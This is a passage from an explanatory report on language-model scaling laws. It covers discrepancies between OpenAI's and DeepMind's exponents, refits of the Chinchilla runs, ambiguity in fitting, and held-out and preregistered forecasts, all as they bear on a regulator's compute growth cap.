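The output layer turns the model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. OpenAI left out this layer's compute along with the embeddings. That choice excludes about 94% of the parameters that use compute in the smallest model that Porian and colleagues trained, and about 8% in the largest.

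The warmup mattered because OpenAI had given every model the same one, 3,000 updates or about 1.6 billion tokens. The best amount of text for the smallest models was close to that or below it, so they had to train on extra text to get past the warmup. At small budgets, this made the best model look smaller than it should have and the best amount of text look larger. The effect disappeared as budgets grew, which made the best model size seem to rise very fast.

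The tuning covered the batch size, the learning rate and how long the optimizer averages over past updates. With OpenAI's fixed batch size, the best small models trained for only a few hundred updates, which is probably too few. The final setup reached DeepMind's exponent with a constant learning rate, so matching the learning-rate decay to the length of each run can't be essential, although Hoffmann and colleagues had suggested it might be.

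The two explanations overlap but give different weights to the causes. Porian and colleagues' corrections lowered the exponent on RefinedWeb by 0.34, of which counting accounts for 0.13, the warmup for 0.10, and tuning for about 0.10. Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to counting, partly because they were explaining the corrected figure of 0.73, while Porian and colleagues started from the uncorrected 0.88. When Porian and colleagues kept the tuned optimizer but put back the long warmup and the missing compute, they got 0.72, almost exactly OpenAI's corrected exponent. Their account seems stronger, since they trained with about a thousand times the compute of Pearce and Song's runs and changed the warmup directly. But they made the corrections in only one order, and each correction's share might change in another.

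Porian and colleagues tuned their settings on models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that DeepMind's results recommend, and this could have favoured DeepMind's answer. They estimated that perfect tuning at every ratio would move the exponent by less than 0.032, further from OpenAI's figure. Results on other text are also mostly close to 0.5. Hoffmann and colleagues got 0.50 on another web collection and 0.53 on computer code. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported 0.578 on OpenWebText2, but Porian and colleagues suspect this result came from training on the same text more than once.

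A regulator could not have spotted the problem from the quality of the fit. On RefinedWeb, the fit with OpenAI's settings explained 99.9% of the variation in the best model size and gave a 95% interval of 0.82 to 0.85 for the exponent. The corrected fit explained 99.7%. OpenAI's wide range of compute did not help, because the extra range came from tiny models, where the distortions were largest.

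### Why the loss exponents look so different

The loss exponents differ even more than the allocation exponents. OpenAI's are 0.050 or 0.057, while DeepMind's range from 0.155 to 0.178. Most of this gap exists because only DeepMind's law has a floor, so its exponent describes only the part of the loss above that floor.

Under a law with a floor, a 1% rise in compute lowers L − E by about α%. As a share of the whole loss, the fall is smaller by the ratio (L − E)/L, so the slope of the whole loss on logarithmic axes is

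−α(L − E)/L

At a loss of 2.5 with a floor of 1.69, the floor makes up about two thirds of the loss, leaving 0.81 above it. An α of 0.155 then gives a slope of magnitude 0.155 × 0.81/2.5, or 0.050, which is OpenAI's corrected exponent.

With the same floor and α, the slope falls from 0.090 at a loss of 4 to 0.068 at a loss of 3 and 0.024 at a loss of 2. A plot of the whole loss should therefore bend, yet Kaplan and colleagues saw a nearly straight line over many orders of magnitude and no sign of a floor. The missing compute helps explain this. It shifts the smallest runs to the left on the plot, which flattens the steepest part of the curve so that its slope looks much like the rest. When Pearce and Song fitted a law without a floor to their artificial curves, counting compute as OpenAI had, they got a loss exponent of 0.066, or 0.069 with the refitted constants. Both are close to 0.057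 but above it, so some of the difference probably comes from the text or the training setup.

Porian and colleagues found that the loss curve from OpenAI's settings nearly coincides with the curve after all the corrections. The long warmup and poor tuning made small runs look worse than they should, while leaving out some of the compute understated how much those runs used, and these errors roughly cancelled. The team calls this a possible coincidence. If the errors also cancelled in the 2020 experiments, OpenAI's curve of loss against compute was about right within its range, even though the advice on model size was wrong.

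Adding a floor does not remove all the disagreement. After their corrections, Porian and colleagues fitted a floor and got a loss exponent of about 0.1. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, got 0.093 from small models after subtracting a floor of 1.9. They point out that Hoffmann and colleagues used different text and a different tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). The tokenizer alone may not explain the disagreement, because Kaplan and colleagues expected a change of tokenizer to multiply the loss by a constant, which would leave the exponent unchanged. Halving the loss above the floor takes about 50 times the compute if α is 0.178 and about 1,700 times if it is 0.093. Under a cap of 0.2 OOM a year, compute would take about eight and a half years to grow by the first amount and sixteen years to grow by the second.

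### The same starting point, two forecasts

Suppose that a model today has a loss of 2.5, and that the regulator can't tell whether to use a law without a floor and an exponent of 0.050, or one with a floor of 1.69 and an exponent of 0.155. The earlier comparison of two such laws matched only the level of the loss. Here both laws also agree on how fast it is falling today, and the forecasts still separate:

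| Compute relative to today | Years at 0.2 OOM a year | Loss, no floor, exponent 0.050 | Loss, floor of 1.69, exponent 0.155 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3 | 2.33 | 2.34 |
| 100× | 10 | 1.99 | 2.09 |
| 10,000× | 20 | 1.58 | 1.88 |

For the first three years, the choice between the two laws hardly matters. The gap between their forecasts at 4× compute is about 0.01, and Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the loss varied by about 0.02 just from the random numbers used to start a run. After ten years the gap is 0.10, and the law without a floor forecasts a loss that the other law would not reach until the fifteenth year. At around 2,500 times today's compute, the forecast from the law without a floor drops below 1.69, the other law's floor.

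In principle, smaller runs could settle the question now. Extended back to a thousandth of today's compute, the law without a floor gives a loss of 3.53 and the law with a floor gives 4.05, a gap of about 0.5. But Porian and colleagues found that the long warmup and the poor tuning each raised the loss of their lowest-compute runs by up to 0.5. Mistakes in running small experiments can therefore change the loss by as much as the difference the experiments are supposed to detect. Porian and colleagues also fitted a law with a floor to each of their setups, and only the law fitted to the tuned setup forecast larger runs well. In that setup, a single run at about three times the compute of their main experiments landed on the predicted curve.

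Kaplan and colleagues accepted that the loss must have a floor and estimated where their own scaling law would fail. Under their recipe, training text grows only as about C^0.26, but their results on overfitting (a model memorising its training text) implied that it should grow as C^0.54. At some point, the shortage of text would therefore keep the loss above what their law predicted. They estimated that this would happen at around 10^4 petaflop-days, or about 9×10^23 FLOP, with a loss of about 1.7, and said that the compute and the other estimates could be off by a factor of ten either way. Grok 4's training compute, 5×10^26 FLOP, is almost 600 times larger. Their law predicts a loss of about 1.2 for a run of that size, but today's largest models are well past the point where they expected it to fail.

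A regulator who leaves out the floor overestimates how far loss will fall and may set a tighter cap than intended. Setting the floor too high leads to an underestimate, and the cap then allows more compute growth than it should.

### What the wrong allocation cost

Near the best model size, the loss changes little with size. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. An error in the allocation exponent therefore wastes little compute at the scale of the experiments, but it wastes more as the model sizes recommended by the two exponents diverge.

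Gundlach and colleagues estimated a compute multiplier, which is how many times as much compute a developer using OpenAI's recipe needs to match one using DeepMind's. They assumed DeepMind's law was correct and calculated the loss a developer would get by dividing compute as OpenAI advised. Within the range OpenAI had tested, the two recipes perform about equally well. At 1.3×10^22 FLOP, which the team takes as a typical training budget for a notable model in 2023, the multiplier is 3.7. It grows with scale and stays below 10 over much of the range in use today.

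The estimate assumes that developers followed OpenAI's recipe, but the team says it is unclear how many did. DeepMind seems to have followed it only partway with Gopher. OpenAI's corrected law implies about 800 billion parameters and only 120 billion tokens of text for Gopher's compute budget, but Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's formula implies that a well-proportioned run could have matched Gopher's loss with roughly a third of the compute, and the loss of a model that followed OpenAI's recipe fully with roughly a tenth.

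A multiplier of 3.7 is large for a compute growth cap because it equals 0.57 OOM, or nearly three years of growth at 0.2 OOM a year. Developers got it by changing the ratio of text to parameters, without increasing the compute that a cap would count. A regulator who had fitted a scaling law to models built with the old recipe would have forecast too high a loss for the first large model built with the new one. The regulator could not have predicted the jump from small experiments, because the two recipes differ so little at small scale.

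Gundlach and colleagues argue that some improvements in method help only at large scale, and that researchers find them by training at large scale. They therefore think that limits on compute, including legal ones, could also slow progress in algorithms. If so, a cap would slow AI progress by more than the lost compute growth alone suggests. Their evidence is mostly extrapolation from small models, the largest with 29 million parameters, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

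DeepMind's rule of about 20 tokens per parameter is now the standard reference point for allocation. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, for example, uses it for models up to 2.6 billion parameters, counting embeddings. Its formula for loss has a floor and two power-law terms, with five fitted numbers in total, while OpenAI's law had two. Commercial developers often depart from the rule on purpose. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3 and Gopher trained on only one or two tokens per parameter, while some later developers have gone far above 20 to get small models that are cheap to run. A regulator who fits a scaling law to released models would have to know how much text each one trained on to separate this choice from the effect of compute.

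## What happens when the same training runs are fitted again

Most of the disagreement between OpenAI's and DeepMind's scaling laws comes from differences in the models they trained and how they trained them, but researchers can also disagree when they fit the same runs. At least five groups have refitted DeepMind's Chinchilla runs since 2024, and some of the resulting laws imply several hundred times more compute than others to reach the same loss.

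### How the Chinchilla fit works

DeepMind's third method fits every run with the formula given earlier:

L = E + G/N^p + H/D^q

Each run has a known model size N and amount of text D. Fitting means choosing the other five numbers (E, G, p, H and q) to bring the predicted losses as close as possible to the observed ones.

The method measures closeness on a logarithmic scale. For each run, the residual r is the logarithm of the predicted loss minus the logarithm of the observed loss, so r = 0.01 means that the prediction is about 1% too high. A Huber loss turns each residual into a penalty:

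- r²/2, if |r| is at most δ
- δ·(|r| − δ/2), if |r| is larger than δ

DeepMind set δ to 0.001. For errors larger than that, the penalty grows in proportion to the error instead of its square, which stops a few failed runs from dominating the fit. The penalty for a 10% error is about ten times the penalty for a 1% error, whereas with squared errors it would be a hundred times as large.

The fitting error is the sum of the penalties for all the runs. No equation gives the best five numbers directly, so the procedure searches for them. It starts from a guess, works out which small changes would reduce the fitting error, makes them and repeats until the improvement becomes negligible. This search can stop at a fit that no small change would improve, even if a better fit exists elsewhere. DeepMind therefore started from a grid of 4,500 guesses, with five values for the floor, five for each exponent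 and six for each coefficient (G and H), and kept the best result. The procedure doesn't show how much better the best possible fit would be.

### The 2024 refit

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and colleagues repeated this procedure. DeepMind had not released a table of its results, so the team read the runs from a published scatter plot, where each point's position gave the model size and compute and its colour gave the loss. The colour scale had 256 shades, which fixed each loss to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 of the 400 or more runs and left out five of these that had trained on very little text for their size.

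| | DeepMind, 2022 | Refit, 2024 (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) |
| Model coefficient, G | 406 | 482 (125) |
| Model exponent, p | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| Text coefficient, H | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| Text exponent, q | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |
| Loss exponent, pq/(p+q) | 0.155 | 0.178 |

The text coefficient changed fivefold, yet within the fitting range the two laws give almost the same losses. For a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the 2022 fit gives a loss of 2.16 and the refit gives 2.17. The refit's text term is smaller (0.20 instead of 0.30) because its higher exponent more than offsets its larger coefficient, but its higher floor makes up the difference. Beyond that range, these changes no longer cancel. If developers split compute optimally between parameters and tokens under each law, reaching a loss of 1.90 takes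 10^24 FLOP with the 2022 fit and 2.1×10^25 with the refit. This 21-fold gap equals more than six years of compute growth at 0.2 OOM a year.

Besiroglu and colleagues traced most of the poor fit to rounding. The body of DeepMind's paper gives the text exponent as 0.28, while comments in its source files give 0.2849. For a model trained on 100 billion tokens, using 0.28 makes the text term 13% too large. Even with the unrounded numbers, DeepMind's fit was clearly worse than the best one.

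DeepMind's confidence interval was also suspiciously narrow. It put the allocation exponent between 0.454 and 0.455, a width of 0.001. The refit gave 0.51, with an 80% interval about 0.05 wide. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval 50 times narrower needs 2,500 times as many runs as the refit used, or about 600,000. DeepMind probably had fewer than 500.

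DeepMind's team confirmed the problem after the first version of the refit appeared. They had averaged the penalties over the runs instead of adding them, which made the fitting error hundreds of times smaller. The search stops when its progress looks negligible, so with such small numbers it stopped too early. The bootstrap refits also stopped early, barely moving from their starting points, so they nearly agreed with one another and the interval came out far too narrow.

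Reading colours off a plot may have added errors, and the blog Shape of Code did report mistakes in the team's extraction. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) reduced this doubt with software that decodes the drawing instructions stored in a figure. The software recovered 115 runs, to three or four significant figures, from a Chinchilla figure that plots the loss on an axis. Refitting these runs put the allocation exponent at about 0.50, with an interval about 0.045 wide. The width of 0.001 reappeared when Sun and Xiao started every bootstrap refit from the solution for the full data, a common shortcut. In both accounts, the refits stay too close to where they started.

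In its summary of *Chinchilla Scaling*, Epoch AI lists other work that had already used DeepMind's faulty numbers, including Epoch AI's own upper bound on the compute needed to train a model that could replace human researchers.

DeepMind's practical advice held up much better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested how much various changes to the analysis would alter the original results and confirmed the recommended balance of model size and text. The refit also supports the advice, with about 20 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, where DeepMind's faulty numbers implied about 70. At the larger scale of 10^26 FLOP, however, the refit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. The refit changed the floor and the loss exponent far more than it changed the advice, and a compute growth cap depends on those two values.

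### Different laws that fit equally well

Correcting DeepMind's mistake does not show whether the best fit is much better than other fits. Mlodozeniec and Frei's study examines this using a search that can prove how close a fit is to the best possible one.

The search, called branch and bound, works on boxes, each covering a range of values for every parameter. Mlodozeniec and Frei first rewrite the formula so that raising any parameter raises the predicted loss of every training run. The lowest corner of a box then gives the lowest prediction any fit in the box can make for a run, and the highest corner gives the highest. If a box allows predictions from 2.10 to 2.20 for a run whose observed loss was 2.25, every fit in that box is at least 0.05 too low for that run. Adding up these unavoidable misses over all the runs gives a lower bound on the fitting error anywhere in the box.

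If that bound is worse than the best fit found so far, the search discards the box. Otherwise it cuts the box in half and checks each half the same way. It stops when the best fit found is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest remaining bound, which proves that no fit in the searched region is better by more than that tolerance.

A variant of the search computes the prediction envelope, the range of forecasts from all near-optimal fits at a given scale. It examines the boxes with the most extreme predictions first, drops those that fit the data too badly, and keeps halving the rest until it finds a box that fits well enough throughout.

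They demonstrated the problem on ten artificial runs between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOP. The true loss followed a power law whose exponent changed from 0.47 to 0.33 partway through, with 2% noise added. They chose this shape so that several laws would fit it well. Two fits of the form E + A·C^(−α) had fitting errors within 0.12% of each other, and the better one was provably within 0.02% of the best possible. At 3×10^23 FLOP, 300 times the largest run, the two fits give the 74.6-fold gap in compute mentioned earlier, which is more than nine years of growth at 0.2 OOM a year.

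All the fits within 1% of the best predicted a loss between 0.120 and 0.239 at that scale. The rule that generated the data gives about 0.045, far below this envelope. The rule has no floor, but its change of slope resembles the flattening that a floor produces, which is probably why the fitted laws predict too high a loss. A prediction envelope shows how much the good fits of one formula disagree, and the true loss can lie outside it if the formula is wrong.

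They then turned to four published sets of runs:

| Runs | Number | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's Chinchilla runs | 123 | 6×10^18 to 3×10^21 |
| Meta's runs for Llama 3 | 133 | 6×10^18 to 10^22 |
| Apple's runs on the DCLM text collection | 149 | 10^18 to 3.8×10^22 |
| The Marin Project's Delphi runs | 81 | 3.3×10^18 to 3.6×10^20 |

For each set, they ran the standard procedure from 3,125 starting points and recorded its fitting error. They then searched for other fits with equal or lower error that predicted the highest and lowest losses at 300 times the largest run. The 14- to 146-fold differences in compute given earlier come from these fits. Those differences equal about 6 to 11 years of compute growth at 0.2 OOM a year, or about 1.6 to 3 years at the recent trend of 0.7 OOM a year.

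### Imperfect search and real ambiguity

Part of that range comes from imperfect search, because the worse a standard fit is, the more alternatives match or beat it. If the search had found the exact minimum, the range would have shrunk to a single curve. More starting points usually narrowed the range but did not guarantee a better fit. On the Llama 3 runs, a grid of 32 starting points gave a better fit than one of 3,125.

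A single curve would still understate the uncertainty. Training runs are noisy, so a law that fits slightly worse than the best one may be closer to the truth. Statisticians use the likelihood ratio to decide how much worse a fit can be before the data count against it. For a 95% interval from about 120 runs, it admits fits with errors up to about 2% or 3% above the minimum. With ten runs it admits fits 20% to 50% above. (The exact figures depend on the shape of the noise, and the rule assumes that the runs' errors are independent.)

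By this rule, the 1% tolerance in the artificial example was strict, and ordinary statistical practice would have allowed a wider envelope. The best of the standard fits has an error 2% above the minimum, a difference about as small as can be detected given the noise, so alternatives that fit equally well are credible. The worst, 180% above the minimum, is a bad fit, and a better search would remove much of the range around it. Mlodozeniec and Frei do not estimate how much of the disagreement comes from each cause. They lacked the computing power to certify envelopes for the five-parameter formula at such tight tolerances, so they found the extreme fits by local search. At the fitting errors they used, the true ranges cannot be narrower than the ones they found.

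Better search is quick for simpler formulas. With three parameters, certifying each end of the envelope took under a minute, so a regulator could ask for an envelope along with any forecast from such a formula. But researchers often don't report enough for others to repeat their fits. Mlodozeniec and Frei cite a 2025 survey of scaling-law research, which found that researchers differ widely in the formulas, fitting errors, search algorithms and starting points they use, and often don't report them.

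### Which runs go into the fit

Researchers also have to decide which runs to include. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, refitted the 240 Chinchilla runs that Besiroglu and colleagues had kept and found the best parameters "rather sensitive to the window" of data. They do not say how large this effect is, and they note that their confidence intervals do not account for it. The intervals may also be too narrow because the bootstrap starts each refit from the solution for the full data, the shortcut that Sun and Xiao warned about.

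When Besiroglu and colleagues put back the five runs they had excluded, the estimated loss floor rose from 1.82 to 1.89 and the text exponent from 0.37 to 0.45. These runs are only 2% of the data, and DeepMind trained them with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, far from anything a developer would choose today. Including them still changes the forecast for frontier models. The fit without them predicts a loss of 1.88 for a well-proportioned run of 10^26 FLOP, which is below the floor of the fit that includes them.

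The formula may be this sensitive partly because it uses one text exponent for models of every size. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted each model size separately and got text exponents from about 0.3 to 0.6, with a mean of 0.41. The separate fits had about a sixth of the joint formula's squared error, but they also had many more parameters. In a fairer test, the researchers held out a random fifth of the runs and predicted their losses from the rest. A small neural network and a standard statistical smoother each had roughly half the squared error of the Chinchilla formula.

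These flexible methods don't solve the regulator's problem, because the hidden runs fell within the range of the others and a neural network gives little guidance far beyond its data. To get a scaling law, the team had to find the lowest loss the network predicted at each compute budget and fit a power law to those points, usually after cutting off the ends by hand. That gave a loss exponent of 0.16, while the Chinchilla formula gave 0.178 on the same runs. Halving the loss above the floor takes 76 times the compute with an exponent of 0.16 and 49 times with 0.178.

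### Fixing the exponents in advance

If theory supplied the exponents, a steeper exponent could no longer offset a higher floor, and the runs would only have to determine the floor and the coefficients. Liu and Gore argue for this in *Neural Scaling Universality*, a position paper from June 2026. They divide the loss above the floor into three parts:

- The part due to limited training falls as the cube root of the amount of text. As a model becomes more confident in its predictions, the signal it learns from weakens, and progress slows in a predictable way.
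- The part due to limited width falls in proportion to the width. A model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts interfere with one another, and extra width reduces the interference.
- The part due to limited depth falls in proportion to the number of layers, because the layers make similar small corrections and their errors average out.

The number of parameters, N, grows roughly as width squared times depth. If a developer scales width and depth together, N grows as the cube of either one, so the loss due to model size falls as N^(−1/3). The loss due to the amount of training text, D, falls as D^(−1/3). When compute, C, is divided evenly between N and D, each grows as C^(1/2), and the loss above the floor falls as C^(−1/6). Different data or architectures would change the coefficients but not these exponents.

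If this is right, forecasts become much narrower. This table compares four fits to the Chinchilla runs, assuming the best division of compute under each:

| Fit | Loss exponent | Floor | Loss at 10^26 FLOP | Compute to reach a loss of 1.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2022 | 0.155 | 1.693 | 1.79 | 6×10^24 FLOP |
| Refit, 2024 | 0.178 | 1.817 | 1.88 | 3.8×10^27 FLOP |
| Fixed exponents, model size and text | 1/6 | 1.762 | 1.84 | 5×10^25 FLOP |
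| Fixed exponents, width, depth and text | 1/6 | 1.785 | 1.86 | 2.3×10^26 FLOP |

The two fits with free exponents differ about 600-fold in the compute needed for a loss of 1.85, while the two with fixed exponents differ about fourfold. Part of the 600-fold gap arose because DeepMind's search stopped early, so the standard errors are a better comparison. The 2024 refit's floor has a standard error of 0.03. Raising the floor by that much would put it just below 1.85, so the refit gives little indication of whether any realistic run would reach that loss. With fixed exponents, the standard error is five to ten times smaller, and moving the floor by that smaller amount, with everything else unchanged, changes the compute needed by 20% to 80%.

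This precision depends on the theory, and the evidence for it is mixed. As a check, Liu and Gore let the exponents vary. On Chinchilla they got 0.34 for text, 0.87 for width and 0.97 for depth, where the theory predicts 1/3, 1 and 1. On the Farseer models, another published family, they got 0.35 for text and 0.30 for model size. Each set of exponents implies a loss exponent of about 0.16, close to 1/6. But they had first removed the 10 Chinchilla runs with the least text and the 80 Farseer runs with the highest loss, a fifth of the Farseer runs. They chose these cutoffs to make the fixed-exponent fit as precise as possible, which favours runs that suit the theory. Other experiments also gave much lower loss exponents, about 0.1 for Porian and colleagues and 0.093 for Gundlach and colleagues. For the theory to hold, most of that gap would have to come from errors in the floor or from runs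 too small or too short for the asymptotic law to apply.

Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers to predict random walks on artificial networks whose statistics contain no power laws, and the loss still fell as a power law. This supports Liu and Gore against theorists who attribute scaling laws to power laws in the data. But the exponents changed with the data. The exponent for model size averaged 0.98 on text generated from the frequencies of adjacent token pairs, and 0.50 on real web text. It was about 0.35 on the same kind of web text with a more conventional way of setting the initial weights and learning rates. Liu and Gore expect their exponents to hold only in large, well-trained models, and all of these models had only two layers, so the experiments do not refute them. But they show that exponents can depend on the data and the training setup at a small scale, where a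 regulator would do most of the measuring.

The coefficients would still be unsettled even if the exponents were known. The compute needed to reach a given distance above the floor is proportional to the sixth power of the coefficient on C^(−1/6). Liu and Gore estimate this coefficient at about 1,490 for Farseer, 1,600 for Chinchilla and 2,960 for Pythia, an older open family. Pythia's coefficient is about twice Farseer's, so Pythia would need about 60 times as much compute to reach the same distance above the floor, though its coefficient is uncertain by about 10%. Liu and Gore expect better data, optimizers and architectures to keep lowering the coefficient, and see this as the main way to improve models in the near term. A 10% cut lowers the loss as much as using 1.9 times the compute, which is about 16 months of growth at 0.2 OOM a year.

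## Tests that predict expensive runs from cheap ones

A held-out test can help a regulator choose among scaling laws that fit the same runs almost equally well. Researchers fit a law to some training runs, forecast the losses of other runs, and compare the forecasts with the measured losses.

A close fit is weaker evidence than an accurate prediction of held-out runs, because researchers choose the parameters to match the fitted runs, and a formula with more parameters can always match them more closely. If the held-out runs are a random sample, most of them lie between the fitted runs, so the test covers only interpolation. A test meant to inform a cap has to hold out the runs that used the most compute.

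In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on their own training runs at Meta. On randomly held-out runs, it explained 99.2% of the variation in loss, with an average error of 0.81%. On three runs about ten times larger than any in the main set, its error was 5.2%.

A held-out test can also show that a scaling law needs a loss floor. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fits power laws to five small models and forecasts the losses of three larger ones, up to 12 billion parameters. Without a floor, the forecast loss for the largest model is 0.50 too low. Adding a floor cuts the average error from 22% to 6%.

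### Forecasts published before the result

A test on old runs has a weakness, because the researchers already know the answers and may settle on a formula that happens to give them. Forecasting a run that has not finished avoids this. The best-known example is GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted this law to smaller models trained by the same method:

L(C) = a·C^b + c

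Here c is the floor and b is the negative of the loss exponent. The smaller models used 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the run started, without looking at partial results. It measured the loss on its own code, which it had excluded from the training text, and reported that the law predicted the final loss "with high accuracy".

OpenAI did not quantify that accuracy or publish the fitted values of a, b and c. Its plot shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, and the company withheld the model's size, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. The forecast is good evidence that a developer with a carefully controlled training recipe can extrapolate over three or four orders of magnitude of compute, but without these details a regulator can't check it or reuse the law.

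The Marin project, an open effort run by the nonprofit Open Athena, publishes what OpenAI withheld. FriendliAI's *About Delphi* describes Marin's Delphi models, all trained by one recipe with between 3×10^18 and 10^23 FLOP. The team registered a forecast for the largest run in advance, using runs with at most a 300th of its compute, and came within 0.2% of the final loss. That accuracy is striking because Mlodozeniec and Frei's near-optimal fits to the smaller Delphi runs gave compute estimates that differed at least 14-fold when extrapolated equally far. Marin's forecast was right to within a few percent of compute, but one success can't show whether its procedure would reliably pick the right fit.

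Marin has since forecast runs of a different design, the mixture of experts, in which each token uses only a fraction of the model's parameters. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, gives a preregistered loss of 2.252 for one of these runs, which finished slightly below that. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, reports that this run and another of 1.2×10^23 FLOP finished within 1% of their targets.

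The project's largest run, of about 2.5×10^24 FLOP, finished pretraining on 5 November 2026. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) had announced a public forecast for it, again based on runs 300 times smaller. The team planned to keep improving the model during training, so they treated the forecast as a lower bound on performance. Dial reports that they changed the text mixture and lengthened the model's input partway through. If the loss is lower than forecast, it will be hard to tell whether the gap comes from those changes or from an error in the scaling law.

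The method also works outside language models. *Predict before you train* (2026) fits a law to particle-physics models and forecasts results for five larger ones, with up to 113 times the compute. The largest error was 0.66%.

### The Skaling formula and its 112 held-out runs

Videau and colleagues argue that part of the Chinchilla formula's error comes from its shape. The formula adds a term for model size to a term for text, so extra text lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model. Their alternative, the Skaling law, raises the sum to a power k:

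L = E + (G/N^p + H/D^q)^k

If k is 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. If k is below 1, extra text helps a large model more than a small one. For example, if k is 0.4 and the two terms inside the brackets both equal 1, halving the text term lowers the loss by 0.143. If a larger model has already halved the other term, halving the text term lowers the loss by 0.176, or 23% more.

The team tested the formula on 404 Farseer runs between 1.6×10^18 and 4.1×10^21 FLOP. They sorted runs into 14 groups by tokens per parameter and held out the eight with the most compute in each group, 112 in all. They then fitted each formula once to all the cheaper runs. The table gives the average error in the forecast loss:

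| Formula | 1.8–7 tokens per parameter | 10–40 (near compute-optimal) | 56–158 | All 112 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, five parameters | 1.52% | 3.47% | 1.94% | 2.34% |
| Farseer, nine parameters | 0.46% | 1.20% | 0.73% | 0.80% |
| Skaling, six parameters | 0.45% | 0.88% | 0.42% | 0.60% |
| Separate power law for each group | 1.32% | 0.77% | 0.86% | 0.99% |

The Skaling law has the lowest overall error, at 0.60%. The Chinchilla formula does worst in the compute-optimal band, where its error is 3.47%, compared with 0.88% for Skaling. This band matters most to a regulator because it is where developers get the lowest loss for their compute. A simple power law with a floor, fitted separately to each group, does slightly better than Skaling in that band, but it doesn't help forecast a model with a different balance of size and text.

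The improvement is less certain for forecasts that extrapolate further. On seven Farseer runs well beyond the main set in both model size and amount of training text, the two formulas had nearly the same error, 2.3% for the Skaling law and 2.5% for the Chinchilla formula. But on Meta's three largest runs, the Skaling law's error was 0.7% and the Chinchilla formula's was 5.2%. On DeepMind's original runs, the fitted k was 0.77, closer to the Chinchilla formula, and neither formula was consistently better. Videau and colleagues suggest that different training recipes partly explain why k varies between sets of runs.

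The loss floor is also uncertain. On Farseer, the Chinchilla formula gives 0.45 and the Skaling law gives 0.03. The team does not take the lower value literally, because none of the runs is large enough for the loss to level off, and a smaller k can have a similar effect to a higher floor.

The two laws also recommend different amounts of text. The main text of *Skaling* describes a 100-fold gap in tokens per parameter at frontier scale, but the gap in its appendix is smaller. At 2×10^25 FLOP, the Chinchilla fit recommends about 380 tokens per parameter, while the Skaling law and two estimates that assume no formula recommend 20 to 40, a gap of 10- to 19-fold. With the appendix's exponents, the gap would reach 100-fold only somewhere above 10^29 FLOP. For a fixed amount of compute, a tenfold gap means that one law's recommended model is about three times larger than the other's, and a 100-fold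 gap means it is ten times larger. It is also unsettled whether the recommended ratio rises or falls with compute, because on Meta's own runs the Skaling law recommends more text per parameter as compute grows, rather than less.

### Which runs the fit needs

A law can also fail a held-out test because the fitted runs never varied model size and the amount of training text independently. Many developers train a series of models at one ratio, such as 20 tokens per parameter. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, proved that such a series can't separate the two terms of the Chinchilla formula well.

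If D = mN, where m is the fixed ratio, the formula becomes

L = E + G/N^p + (H/m^q)/N^q

When p and q are close, as in DeepMind's fits, both terms shrink at nearly the same rate as the model grows, so raising G and lowering H in the right proportion leaves the forecast almost unchanged. For example, with both exponents at 0.3 and m at 20 tokens per parameter, raising G by 41 and lowering H by 100 has practically no effect. But at 100 tokens per parameter, the same changes raise the forecast loss of a billion-parameter model by 0.03.

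To measure the damage, they trained about 1,900 models of 5 million to 77 million parameters and compared two ways of choosing the runs. One used 12 fixed ratios, from 1 to 5 tokens per parameter. The other paired each of ten model sizes with each of 12 amounts of text. They fitted four scaling laws to the runs from each design, on five collections of text, and tested the fits on the same held-out runs just outside the training ranges.

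| Design | Variation explained, fitted runs | Variation explained, held-out runs | Root-mean-square error in loss, held-out runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan of fixed ratios | 98.5% | 83.7% | 0.237 |
| Grid of sizes and text | 95.3% | 93.2% | 0.156 |

Fits to the fan design matched their own runs more closely, but fits to the grid design forecast new runs better, with lower held-out error in 97.3% of 1,500 paired comparisons. The two designs also led to quite different estimates of how the best model size grows with training compute, C. On Wikipedia text, the Chinchilla formula implied growth as C^0.36 when fitted to the fan and C^0.68 when fitted to the grid.

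Kricheli and colleagues offer a check that researchers can make before training anything, based on how widely the ratio of tokens to parameters varies across the planned runs. A design with runs at 20 and 400 tokens per parameter passes, while one with runs at 20 and 100 fails the quick version of the check. Of 24 published designs they screened, 13 fail, but DeepMind's passes.

The size of the effect may not carry over to larger models. In ten public sets of runs, grid-like selections beat fan-like selections of the same size only half the time. The grid's advantage also shrinks when the held-out runs continue the fan's ratios, which fits the good results of the separate power laws in the *Skaling* test. A series at one ratio can forecast larger models at that ratio, but its forecasts are less reliable if the developer changes the ratio.

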